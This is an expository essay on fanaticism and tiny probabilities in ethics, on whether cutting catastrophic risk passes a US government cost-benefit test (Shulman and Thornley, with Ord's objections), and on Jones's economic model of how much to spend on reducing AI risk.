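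People may have other reasons to vote, though. Kosonen cites the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who thinks the main one is that a vote helps a candidate who needs votes, even though it almost certainly won't decide the election. Someone could likewise see AI safety work as a contribution to a shared effort rather than a bet on personally saving the world. The voting comparison therefore doesn't prove that we should act on tiny chances, but it does show that each person's share in a large joint project is normally small.

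### Average and marginal contributions

The average is the total reduction in risk divided by the 10,000 people who produce it. Someone deciding whether to join them needs to know the marginal contribution, which is how much the risk would change if one more person took part. This is often lower than the average, because people tend to do the most useful work first. Suppose the first 5,000 people cut the risk by 0.9 percentage points and the next 5,000 cut it by 0.1. The overall average is still one in a million, but the later 5,000 people contribute one in five million each, or 1,600 expected lives. Someone who takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled adds even less.

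A marginal contribution can also be higher than the average. If a safety measure needs all ten people working on it, without any one of them the whole benefit is lost, so each person's marginal contribution is ten times the average.

A project can also increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on Lewis's post worried that safety research might accidentally speed up AI progress or set a young field on the wrong path. If a project has a two-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, it lowers the risk by only one in a million overall.

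These numbers are also much less reliable than the ones for aviation, which come from millions of flights. Another commenter described estimating the value of a year of AI safety work by multiplying five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were off by that much in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 100,000. Brennan adds that the most speculative option often looks best simply because its estimate contains the biggest mistakes.

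One reader of Lewis's post proposed calling a probability Pascalian only if it is both extremely small and poorly supported by evidence. On that view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of stopping an asteroid could be a good reason to act if solid astronomical data supported it. Lewis preferred to lower a doubtful estimate, by orders of magnitude if necessary, and then take the result at face value. Dividing the one-in-a-million share by 100 leaves 80 expected lives, which is still a lot for one person's work.

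An ordinary donor has a much smaller chance of preventing a catastrophe. Using Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, Kosonen calculates that giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion. Whether fanaticism is true matters a great deal when the probabilities are this small.

### The case for fanaticism

Most people's first reaction is that fanaticism must be wrong, but Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when the fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people treat even 1% as zero, their discomfort with much smaller chances is weak evidence against fanaticism, though this gives no positive reason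 to accept it.

Wilkinson's positive case for fanaticism is that the alternatives are worse. If a theory limits how much total value the world can have, then whether a gamble is worth taking today depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and therefore on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. A donor might then need to know about those lives before choosing a charity.

A limit of this kind can also change how we rank two options when the stakes of both grow by the same factor. Someone might prefer a 90% chance of saving two lives to saving one life for certain, but prefer the certain option if each option saved a trillion times as many lives. Wilkinson thinks the ranking should stay the same, because each extra life is worth the same however many others there are. A theory can keep the ranking the same and still reject fanaticism, but only by drawing a sharp line between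 two almost identical probabilities. Even the biggest prize at the slightly lower probability would then be no better than a trivial prize at the slightly higher one.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why every position here has a drawback. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, then one that gives about a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, because it multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

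There are three ways to respond:

- A reckless theory recommends accepting a tiny enough chance of a big enough prize. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- A timid theory says that at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large.
- An intransitive theory says that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

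Recklessness implies that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite good. Intransitivity allows circular preferences, which a trader could exploit by charging a small fee for each swap.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity also has strange results, though it may look sensible. In one example, a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new version is clearly better: it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of the winning cases and 999 in the other 1%. Each further change again multiplies the lives saved in the 99% by ten and subtracts one life from the 1%. After 1,000 changes, the raffle saves 10^1,003 lives in 99% of the winning cases and nobody in the rest. Each change looks like a big improvement, but under a timid theory the final raffle may be no better than the original.

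The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox differently in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He thinks decision theory is a tool that breaks down when values are huge, and that we can set it aside when it gives bad results. We could then refuse to pay the mugger, but we would still need a way to tell when the tool has broken down.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

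The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks we should treat very small probabilities as zero, partly because people live only once. Maximizing expected value tends to work well over a long series of independent bets, but nobody lives long enough to win many bets with a one in a quadrillion chance of success. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when people choose for themselves. He thinks it is weaker in ethics, because countless people make choices that affect the world, and some of their long shots will succeed.

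As Kosonen points out, this works only if the bets are sufficiently independent. That is a problem for Wilkinson's reply in the case of AI risk. Unlike donors to unrelated medical projects, who may see some of them succeed, donors trying to prevent the same AI catastrophe all share one outcome. Humanity also can't average its results over repeated trials, because it can go extinct only once.

How small is small enough to ignore? Kosonen reports that Monton's own threshold is about one in two quadrillion, close to the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row. He thinks other people may reasonably choose different thresholds. Two 18th-century French thinkers, Buffon and Condorcet, set theirs much higher. Buffon's was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. Here is how their thresholds compare with the chances of making a difference to AI risk:

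| Threshold or contribution | Probability |
|---|---|
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| $10,000 given to AI safety, as Kosonen calculates | 1 in 10 billion |
| Average share of 10,000 people who cut the risk by one point | 1 in a million |
| Condorcet's threshold | 1 in 144,768 |
| $1 billion spent on AI safety, on the same assumptions as the $10,000 gift | 1 in 100,000 |
| Buffon's threshold | 1 in 10,000 |

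On Monton's threshold, even a $1 gift would count, because its one-in-100-trillion chance is 20 times the threshold. On Buffon's, even $1 billion of spending would have too small a chance to count. So a critic who says we should ignore tiny chances also has to defend a particular threshold.

Any threshold has the problem that we can divide one event into many smaller ones. A 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above every threshold in the table. But if we spread it evenly over the century's roughly 877,000 hours, the chance in each hour is about one in a billion. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each hour separately could therefore ignore the whole risk.

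The simplest version of the rule also treats a tiny chance of saving a life the same as no chance, even when taking the chance has no downside. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. The result no longer depends on how finely we divide the events in between.

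### Do these rules defeat longtermism?

Kosonen considers three ways in which ignoring small probabilities might undermine longtermism, and argues that none of them succeeds.

The "Low Risks Argument" is that existential catastrophes are too unlikely to worry about. Kosonen replies that leading estimates of the risk this century are far above any reasonable threshold for ignoring it. Tail discounting would probably count extinction even if the chance were tiny, because extinction in the near future is neither the best nor the worst possible outcome, since a future full of suffering could be worse.

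The "Small Future Argument" is that if we ignore unlikely possibilities like space settlement and digital minds, too few future people are left for longtermism to be true. Kosonen tests this with a donor who could save about 2.5 lives by giving $10,000 to a bednet charity. Giving the money to AI safety instead would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion, which would do more good if the expected number of people in the far future is above 25 billion. With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, humanity needs an expected lifespan of only 265 years from now, including the first century, which she doesn't count as the far future.

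That threshold is surprisingly low, since it would be met even if the risk of extinction were 0.38% a year, or about 31% a century. By contrast, on Kosonen's figures, preventing pandemics would beat bednets only if humanity could expect to survive for about 900,000 years, and detecting asteroids only if it could expect to survive for about 600 million. The argument for AI safety therefore doesn't require an astronomically large future population, but it does depend on the assumption that $1 billion would reduce the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. If the true effect were 100 times smaller, the donor would need 2.5 trillion future people instead of 25 billion.

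The "No Difference Argument" is the most serious of the three arguments because it concerns the probability that a donor's gift makes a difference. AI may cause a catastrophe whatever the donor does, cause one only if the donor doesn't give, or cause none either way. A donor who ignores the unlikely case in which the gift matters will see no benefit in giving to AI safety and will choose bednets.

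Kosonen shows that this way of reasoning can lead to circular preferences. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, and a donor ignores any chance below 2% of making a difference. There are three options:

- Bednets save two lives and leave the risk at 5%.
- Pure AI safety saves nobody directly but cuts the risk to 3%.
- A mixed program saves one life and cuts the risk to 4%.

The donor prefers pure AI safety to bednets because it cuts the risk by two percentage points, which is enough to count. The donor ignores differences of one point, so the other two comparisons depend only on the lives saved by bednets. The donor therefore prefers bednets, which save two lives, to the mixed program, which saves one, but also prefers the mixed program to pure AI safety, so no option is best.

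She also describes an asteroid that will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. Many defense systems could try, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success. If enough try, one will probably succeed, but if every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. To avoid this, each operator has to consider whether the whole group has a reasonable chance of making a difference, a principle Kosonen calls "Collective Difference-Making". She argues that people who ignore small probabilities face a dilemma. If they accept the principle, AI safety donors together have a substantial enough chance of making a difference, and the No Difference Argument fails. If they reject it, operators who follow their rule will let the asteroid hit.

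This principle also separates AI safety from Pascal's mugging. Even if everyone on Earth paid the man from the Seventh Dimension, he would be no more likely to be telling the truth. With the asteroid, every additional attempt raises the chance of success. AI safety is like the asteroid if more work makes a solution more likely, and more like the mugging if no amount of work could help. Extra work is also pointless if AI companies are bound to solve the problem anyway.

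Kosonen admits that Collective Difference-Making has problems. It is unclear whose choices should count, and a person's obligations may depend on what strangers on distant planets do. A donor who follows Buffon could also object that the $1 billion in her example gives even the whole group only a one-in-100,000 chance. But the group could give more than $1 billion, which would raise that chance.

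### Small probabilities and small differences

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that a donation to reduce extinction risk usually involves no outcomes with tiny probabilities. Humanity has a substantial chance of surviving and a substantial chance of going extinct, and the donation shifts a tiny amount of probability from extinction to survival. Similarly, both candidates in an election may have a good chance of winning with or without one extra vote.

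This matters because some theories that avoid fanaticism in simple cases don't avoid it here. If a project cuts the extinction risk from 50% to very slightly less, tail discounting gives it as much weight as ordinary expected value does. A theory that limits total value can favor the project even more strongly than expected value does. If the future will probably be very good as long as humanity survives, the world is likely to end up near the limit, where saving one more life adds almost nothing but preventing extinction still adds a great deal.

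Tarsney doesn't think the distinction makes the worry disappear. Someone who dislikes giving up a sure good for a tiny chance will probably also dislike giving it up for a tiny change in a larger chance. But a rule against ever doing so has a serious flaw. Suppose a person always prefers a small guaranteed gain in every possible state of the world to avoiding a large loss in just one of them. A simple case has three equally likely states, with higher numbers being better:

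| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each move down the table adds 1 in every state and then subtracts 4 in one of them. The person prefers B to A, C to B, and D to C, but D is worse than A in every state. A one-in-three chance is not tiny, but the same thing happens with a million states and larger losses, where each move has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss.

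Tarsney suggests that rationality may allow us to leave some of these options unranked, in which case people don't have to be fanatics. On this view, a donor who gives up saving 2.5 lives for a one-in-ten-billion reduction in extinction risk may not be making a mistake, but neither is one who chooses the bednets.

### Fanaticism without longtermism, and longtermism without fanaticism

The dying person who accepts all the devil's offers is a fanatic but need not be a longtermist, since the only life at stake is their own. Instead of a long-lasting prize, the devil could offer more and more intense happiness within a single year, and someone who cared about nothing after that year could still accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of it.

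A legislator might ignore all probabilities below 1% and believe that a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 10% to 5%. In one of Kosonen's estimates, which is based on natural risks alone, humanity has another 87,000 years and about 12 trillion future people. On that estimate, the treaty would save 600 billion future lives in expectation, compared with 400 million among people alive today. A legislator who supports the treaty mainly for those future people is a longtermist but not a fanatic. A colleague who cares only about people alive today could also vote for it, because of the 400 million.

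## Would reducing catastrophic risk pass a government cost-benefit test?

A government can decide how much to spend on catastrophic risk without settling whether fanaticism is true or how much future generations matter. Shulman and Thornley analyze global catastrophes with the same cost-benefit method that agencies use for car crashes, air pollution and dangerous jobs, counting only American lives. They cite the judge Richard Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* as a precedent.

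### How agencies value a small cut in risk

To weigh lives saved against money spent, an agency needs a price for safety. The usual one is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) defines as the total amount people would pay for small safety improvements that together prevent one death on average.

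Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Their value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $14.2 million. VSL reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves and isn't meant to measure what a particular person's life is worth.

Economists estimate the VSL either by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death or by studying behavior, such as what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets or how much more employers pay for risky work. According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies on surveys.

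The $14.2 million in the example is DOT's current figure for analyses with a 2025 base year (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, updated March 2026). The figure rises with prices and incomes, and was $9.1 million for 2012 and $11.8 million for 2021. Some details remain in dispute. In February 2026, for example, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) withdrew a consumer safety agency's guidance that had doubled the VSL for children.

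Agencies often test several values for a statistical life, because the choice can decide whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010) found that some also use "break-even" analysis, which calculates how large the benefits would have to be to equal the costs. This is useful when nobody knows how well a measure will work, as is the case with AI safety measures.

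### Which discount rate applies?

Safety measures often cost money years before they save anyone. Agencies discount these later benefits, partly because the money could have earned a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. At a discount rate of 7% a year, $100 of benefits ten years from now counts as $51 today, compared with $74 at 3%.

Agencies take the discount rates for regulations from Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the 2003 version, OMB tells agencies to use both 3% and 7%. In November 2023, OMB issued a new version that lowered the rate to 2%. OMB (2023) started with the average return on US government debt after inflation over 30 years, which was 1.7%, and added 0.3 percentage points to match a different measure of inflation.

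The lower rate is no longer in effect. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, agencies began applying the new circular to proposed rules in March 2024, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. OMB did so because an executive order required it to reinstate the 2003 version (White House 2025). That version is still in force, as OMB's list of memoranda shows no replacement up to late June 2026.

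Most of what Shulman and Thornley propose is public spending, which comes under a separate document, Circular A-94. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version, whose standard discount rate is 7% after inflation. OMB (2026) also publishes much lower rates, such as 1.6% over ten years, for narrower decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building. It says these rates don't apply to regulations or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. So the 7% rate in Shulman and Thornley's main calculation is still a cautious choice under current rules.

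At a discount rate of 7% a year, a death a century from now counts about 1/870 as much as a death today. A program that passes the test at that rate must therefore pass because of its effects in the next few decades.

### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley start with Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. They conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

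They then propose a package of measures for the US government to fund for a decade:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, at the level of the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor US wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A bigger budget for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
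| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and AI governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

To be safe, they round the total up to $400 billion. They calculate the benefits as follows:

1. The package lowers the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A global catastrophe kills at least five billion people out of fewer than nine billion. An American's chance of dying in one is therefore at least 5/9, and the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
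3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The government pays all the costs now, while the benefits arrive only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.

The benefits are about 1.6 times the costs. Some of the Americans who would benefit are not yet born, but Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to people alive in 2025. That share alone is worth about $517 billion, which still exceeds the $400 billion cost. On these figures, the package would cost about $1,200 per American and give each a reduction in risk worth about $1,960.

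The VSL is based on risky jobs, where the changes in risk are similar in size to the one considered here. A cut of 0.055 percentage points over ten years reduces each person's risk of death by about 1 in 18,000 per year, not far from the 1-in-10,000 risks that VSL studies often use. The kind of death is different, though, because the danger a construction worker accepts for extra pay doesn't involve everyone else dying as well. Shulman and Thornley think this difference makes their figure too low, if anything. They note that British and American authorities have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is a worse way to die, and they suggest that the same applies to nuclear winter and engineered plagues.

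Shulman and Thornley also check the result using a method common in health economics, which values treatments by the healthy years of life they add. At $100,000 per year, the package's benefits come to about $412 billion, barely above its cost. At $50,000, a threshold that US researchers often cite, the benefits would be about $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail the test. They argue that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and has not kept up with inflation since the mid-1990s, and they believe that many of the individual measures would pass even at that threshold.

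### The less cautious version

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the package's effect than 0.1. If the calculation uses that estimate, the department's main VSL for 2021 and a 3% discount rate, the benefits rise to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the costs. The table shows the effect of each change. The rows with the 2025 VSL use the department's newer figure in the same formula.

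| Case | Cut in risk | VSL | Discount rate | Benefits | Benefits per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Cautious, with the 2025 VSL | 0.1 points | $14.2 million | 7% | $1.3 trillion | $3.30 |
| Cautious, with a larger cut | 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| Less cautious | 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8 trillion | $20 |
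| Less cautious, with the 2025 VSL | 0.5 points | $14.2 million | 3% | $9.7 trillion | $24 |

Using the newer VSL makes the package look slightly more cost-effective than it is, because the cost estimates are several years old and prices have risen since. The result depends more on how much the package reduces risk than on the VSL or the discount rate, and the estimate of that reduction has the least evidence behind it.

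Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that their estimate of how much the package would reduce risk is a judgment. To make it plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match what we know about our own and differ in everything we are unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, which they call a low bar. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points looks small next to their estimate of the total risk, since it is only about a twentieth of it. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points is a bolder claim, because the package would have to remove more than a quarter of the total. On the cautious figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points.

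### What would the AI part have to achieve?

More than 90% of the listed cost is for preventing pandemics, and that part of the package has a separate justification. COVID-19 cost the US an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent about one in five to justify their cost. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable. This justification doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

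AI safety has no comparable record to draw on. A reader could therefore accept the whole calculation because of the pandemic measures and learn almost nothing about AI. Shulman and Thornley don't give a separate result for the AI part, but their cautious figures are enough to work out a break-even point:

- A cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion.
- AI safety and governance cost up to $10 billion.
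- 0.1 × 10 ÷ 646 ≈ 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 65,000.

Counting only the benefits to Americans alive today raises this to about 0.0019 points, and using the 2025 VSL halves it. The cost is about $30 per American, spread over a decade.

The required reduction is very small. Ord's estimate for AI implies a risk of about 1% per decade, so the $10 billion would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk. If $1 billion achieves what Greaves and MacAskill assume, $10 billion would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, over six times what is needed. However, they were considering the whole century, while the government's calculation here counts only catastrophes prevented within ten years.

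Ord's 10% also includes takeovers that leave billions of people alive, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a risk of mass death. If only one AI catastrophe in five killed as many people as they assume, the program would have to cut the total risk by five times as much, or about 0.008 percentage points. That is still a low requirement, but confidence that AI safety spending meets it depends on how reliable the estimates of its effects are.

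A government that ignored probabilities below Buffon's threshold would count the full package's one-in-1,000 effect but not the effect of an AI program that only just broke even. If it used Condorcet's lower threshold, it would count both.

Passing this test would support spending on research and governance, but it would not show that the government should slow AI companies down, because the $10 billion excludes the losses from delay. A new regulation would also be harder to adopt, because the White House order that restored Circular A-4 requires agencies to find ten existing rules to eliminate for each new one.

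### The premises

The argument for the whole package uses these premises:

- The ten-year risk of a global catastrophe is high enough for the package to lower it by 0.1 points.
- The package would lower it by at least that much.
- An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9.
- The VSL for everyday dangers is not too high for catastrophes.
- The package costs no more than $400 billion.
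- A government should weigh small changes in risk by their expected value, as it does for road safety.
- It should fund life-saving measures whose benefits exceed their costs.

With the $517 billion figure, none of them gives any value to people who are not yet born.

The last premise is a recommendation and doesn't legally bind government spending. Executive orders since the Reagan administration have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies did this badly. But Congress can reject a program that passes the test. Economic models such as Charles Jones's instead estimate how much of its income a society should spend on reducing AI risk.

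### Ord's objections to the numbers

Toby Ord, whose estimates supply most of the risk figures, read a draft and objected to several parts of the argument. He was sympathetic to the idea that concern for people alive today can justify substantial spending, but doubted that it could justify the whole package.

He pointed out that the result depends on the size and wealth of the US. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its government used a VSL about a fifth as high, so the same cut in risk is worth about 1/25 as much to the British government. The package would fail there by a wide margin. Even on the less cautious version, the benefit-cost ratio would fall from 20 to 0.8. A $10 billion AI program would do better, but its break-even point would still be about 25 times higher for Britain than for the US on the same assumptions.

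Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. For example, a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the US alone on the cautious figures, but a group of countries could each pay less than the measure is worth to them. Ord answered that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when everyone would benefit. Thornley cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a success. Cost-benefit analysis had suggested that the US would gain from phasing them out alone and would gain more if others joined.

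Ord's other main criticism was that the package's benefits, only 1.6 times its costs, are an average, and the package probably contains some measures that do much better than that and some that fail. A government that tested each measure, or each additional billion dollars, would fund only what passed. He expected a "notably more modest" package to pass. Thornley accepted that this was important, but said that the main calculation was deliberately pessimistic at almost every step and that each measure would plausibly pass on reasonable assumptions. He then wrote a new paragraph with less conservative figures.

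That reply works if the package lowers the risk by 0.5 points. If the correct figure is 0.1, the newer VSL alone leaves a margin of about three to one for the average measure, and Ord's worry about the weaker measures remains. That worry has less force against AI safety. The AI part would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.0015 points, which is less than a fiftieth of the package's cautious 0.1-point cut.

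Ord added that officials usually disapprove of basing large spending decisions on speculative estimates. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem and suggested pointing out that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. This is true, but the guess may be biased.

### Does the future-value argument demand too much?

Shulman and Thornley also argue, on political grounds, that the future-value argument goes too far, because it supports not only more spending on safety but also extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk. They credit Bostrom and Posner with similar points.

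On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves a million lives. If the US government valued those lives at $7 million each without discounting, it should be willing to pay $7 trillion for that cut, roughly its total annual spending. Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists against counting future generations in a measure's benefits and then judging the measure by the thresholds governments use for ordinary safety programs. They cite Jason Matheny's 2007 article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* as an example of this practice.

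A government that followed the argument strictly might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or keep groups of people permanently isolated underground so that they could rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut programs such as Social Security, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

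Ord disagreed that longtermists must go this far. Someone can think people matter equally whenever they live and still believe there are limits to what the state may force one generation to give up for another. Similarly, believing foreigners matter equally doesn't commit anyone to giving away most of the national income. He advised raising the world's spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, with 1% of world output as a possible long-term target. He also doubted that any serious person favored ignoring political limits altogether.

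Thornley replied that the charge of overshooting was aimed at one well-known argument, which is based on the enormous number of good lives the future could contain. He accepted that other longtermist arguments avoid the problem. But he was concerned that a government can't use them to work out how much risk reduction to demand for each billion dollars, as it can with cost-benefit analysis.

The future-value argument seems to justify too much spending if a government treats it as the only consideration, though few of its supporters think a government should. But once they add limits on sacrifice, the budget depends on those limits rather than on the number of future lives.

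Ord also objected to the word "unacceptable", which he thought suggested that there is something undemocratic about speaking up for future people. He argued that elected leaders may act on moral grounds that voters have not yet accepted, and that people admire those who did so to end slavery. Thornley said he had no objection to such advocacy, but he thought it would be wrong and impractical for a government to impose heavy burdens far beyond what citizens were willing to bear for future generations.

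### Would an ordinary policy reduce existential risk almost as much?

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, since it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. One reason is that the two policies would often include the same measures. AI safety research and better biosecurity could save people alive today as well as protect humanity's future, so an ordinary government would fund them anyway.

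Another reason is that each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research practices would halve the first chance and a Nucleic Acid Observatory would halve the second, so either measure alone would remove half a percentage point. With one already in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a percentage point.

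A strong longtermist government would still spend more overall. It would also put less emphasis on nuclear war, because Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening this century but only about a 0.1% chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential.

The claim that the gap is small has less support than the cost-benefit calculation. Shulman and Thornley illustrate it with a chart that they say is not to scale, and they don't estimate how much risk would remain. In their pathogen example, a quarter of the original risk remains after both measures. Even a small remaining risk matters enormously to someone who accepts the future-value argument. With 10^14 lives at stake, an extra 0.01 percentage points of risk means ten billion fewer lives in expectation. If removing most of the danger from AI turned out to be expensive, the policies could diverge a great deal. The argument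 is more convincing as advice about where to begin, when governments have done little and many cheap measures remain.

### Paying for refuges

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for projects that would do little for people alive today but a lot for humanity's future. Their main example is a refuge, a large and well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. A refuge would save too few of today's citizens to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

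A government could still fund refuges if its citizens wanted them. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argued in 2017 that cost-benefit analysis should include what people will pay to uphold their moral commitments. Shulman and Thornley draw on this argument and call what people will pay for this purpose altruistic willingness to pay. There are precedents for counting it. When the US Department of Justice wrote rules on access to public buildings, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay only pennies on average for those who do. A federal appeals court also struck down a measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on the mere existence of wilderness.

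If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think this would be enough for extensive refuges. Longtermists could raise the budget by persuading people to care more about long-term survival.

Some survey evidence suggests that people are open to persuasion. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, 23% of participants judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. This rose to 50% when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The study measured opinions, though, and people who hold this view may not be willing to pay $5 a year to prevent extinction.

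One objection to counting altruism in this way is that people who care about the benefits to others usually care about the costs to them as well, so the two may cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't have to pay for the refuges. Another objection is that charities should fund such things. But many people will contribute only if they know that others will too, and a government can guarantee that through taxes.

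Refuges would probably help more after a pandemic or a nuclear war than against AI, because a hostile AI system that had defeated the world's governments might search for survivors. For AI, altruistic willingness to pay could instead fund more safety research than people's concern for their own survival would justify.

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to not pressing governments, even in private, for more than cost-benefit analysis and citizens' altruism would support. Otherwise, they warn, the public may fear that longtermists would use power to impose burdens on people alive today, and may shut them out altogether. Ord thought cost-benefit analysis was a weak way to win over voters and politicians, many of whom find it boring or repellent, and that appeals to future generations can move people more. Thornley replied that the test was meant to decide which policies to support,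 and that campaigners could argue for those policies in whatever terms worked best.

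## How much spending on AI risk do economic models justify?

Shulman and Thornley tested whether one package of measures would be worth its cost. A program can pass that test and still be much too small, or too large, so economists usually look for the point where another dollar stops being worth spending. Stanford economist Charles Jones looks for that point in spending on AI risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). His main calculation assumes that the typical American is purely selfish and places no value on future generations, so it is a version of the present-people argument.

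### Jones's rule

The person in the model divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After a set period, ten years in the main case, AI either kills everyone or turns out to be permanently safe. Spending more on safety raises the person's chance of surviving but leaves less to live on in the meantime.

The best amount is the one at which the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a simple rule:

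spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

- Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01, which is low: doubling the spending would cut a 1% risk only to about 0.993%.
- Risk is the chance of extinction, for which he uses 1%.
- Value of life is what the person's remaining life is worth, in years of consumption. Jones takes a VSL of $10 million and divides it by average consumption of $56,000 a year, which gives about 180.

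Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of a year's consumption. The result isn't trivial even with a low guess for effectiveness, because the person values staying alive at 180 times a year's consumption.

### The results of the full model

Jones refines this rough estimate with a formula for how the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of that removable part, which Jones describes in his August 2025 slides as a fall from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.625%.

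With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. For the US, that is nearly $5 trillion a year, compared with about $1 billion for the AI measures in Shulman and Thornley's package. The table shows how the result changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
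| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% | 0.93% |
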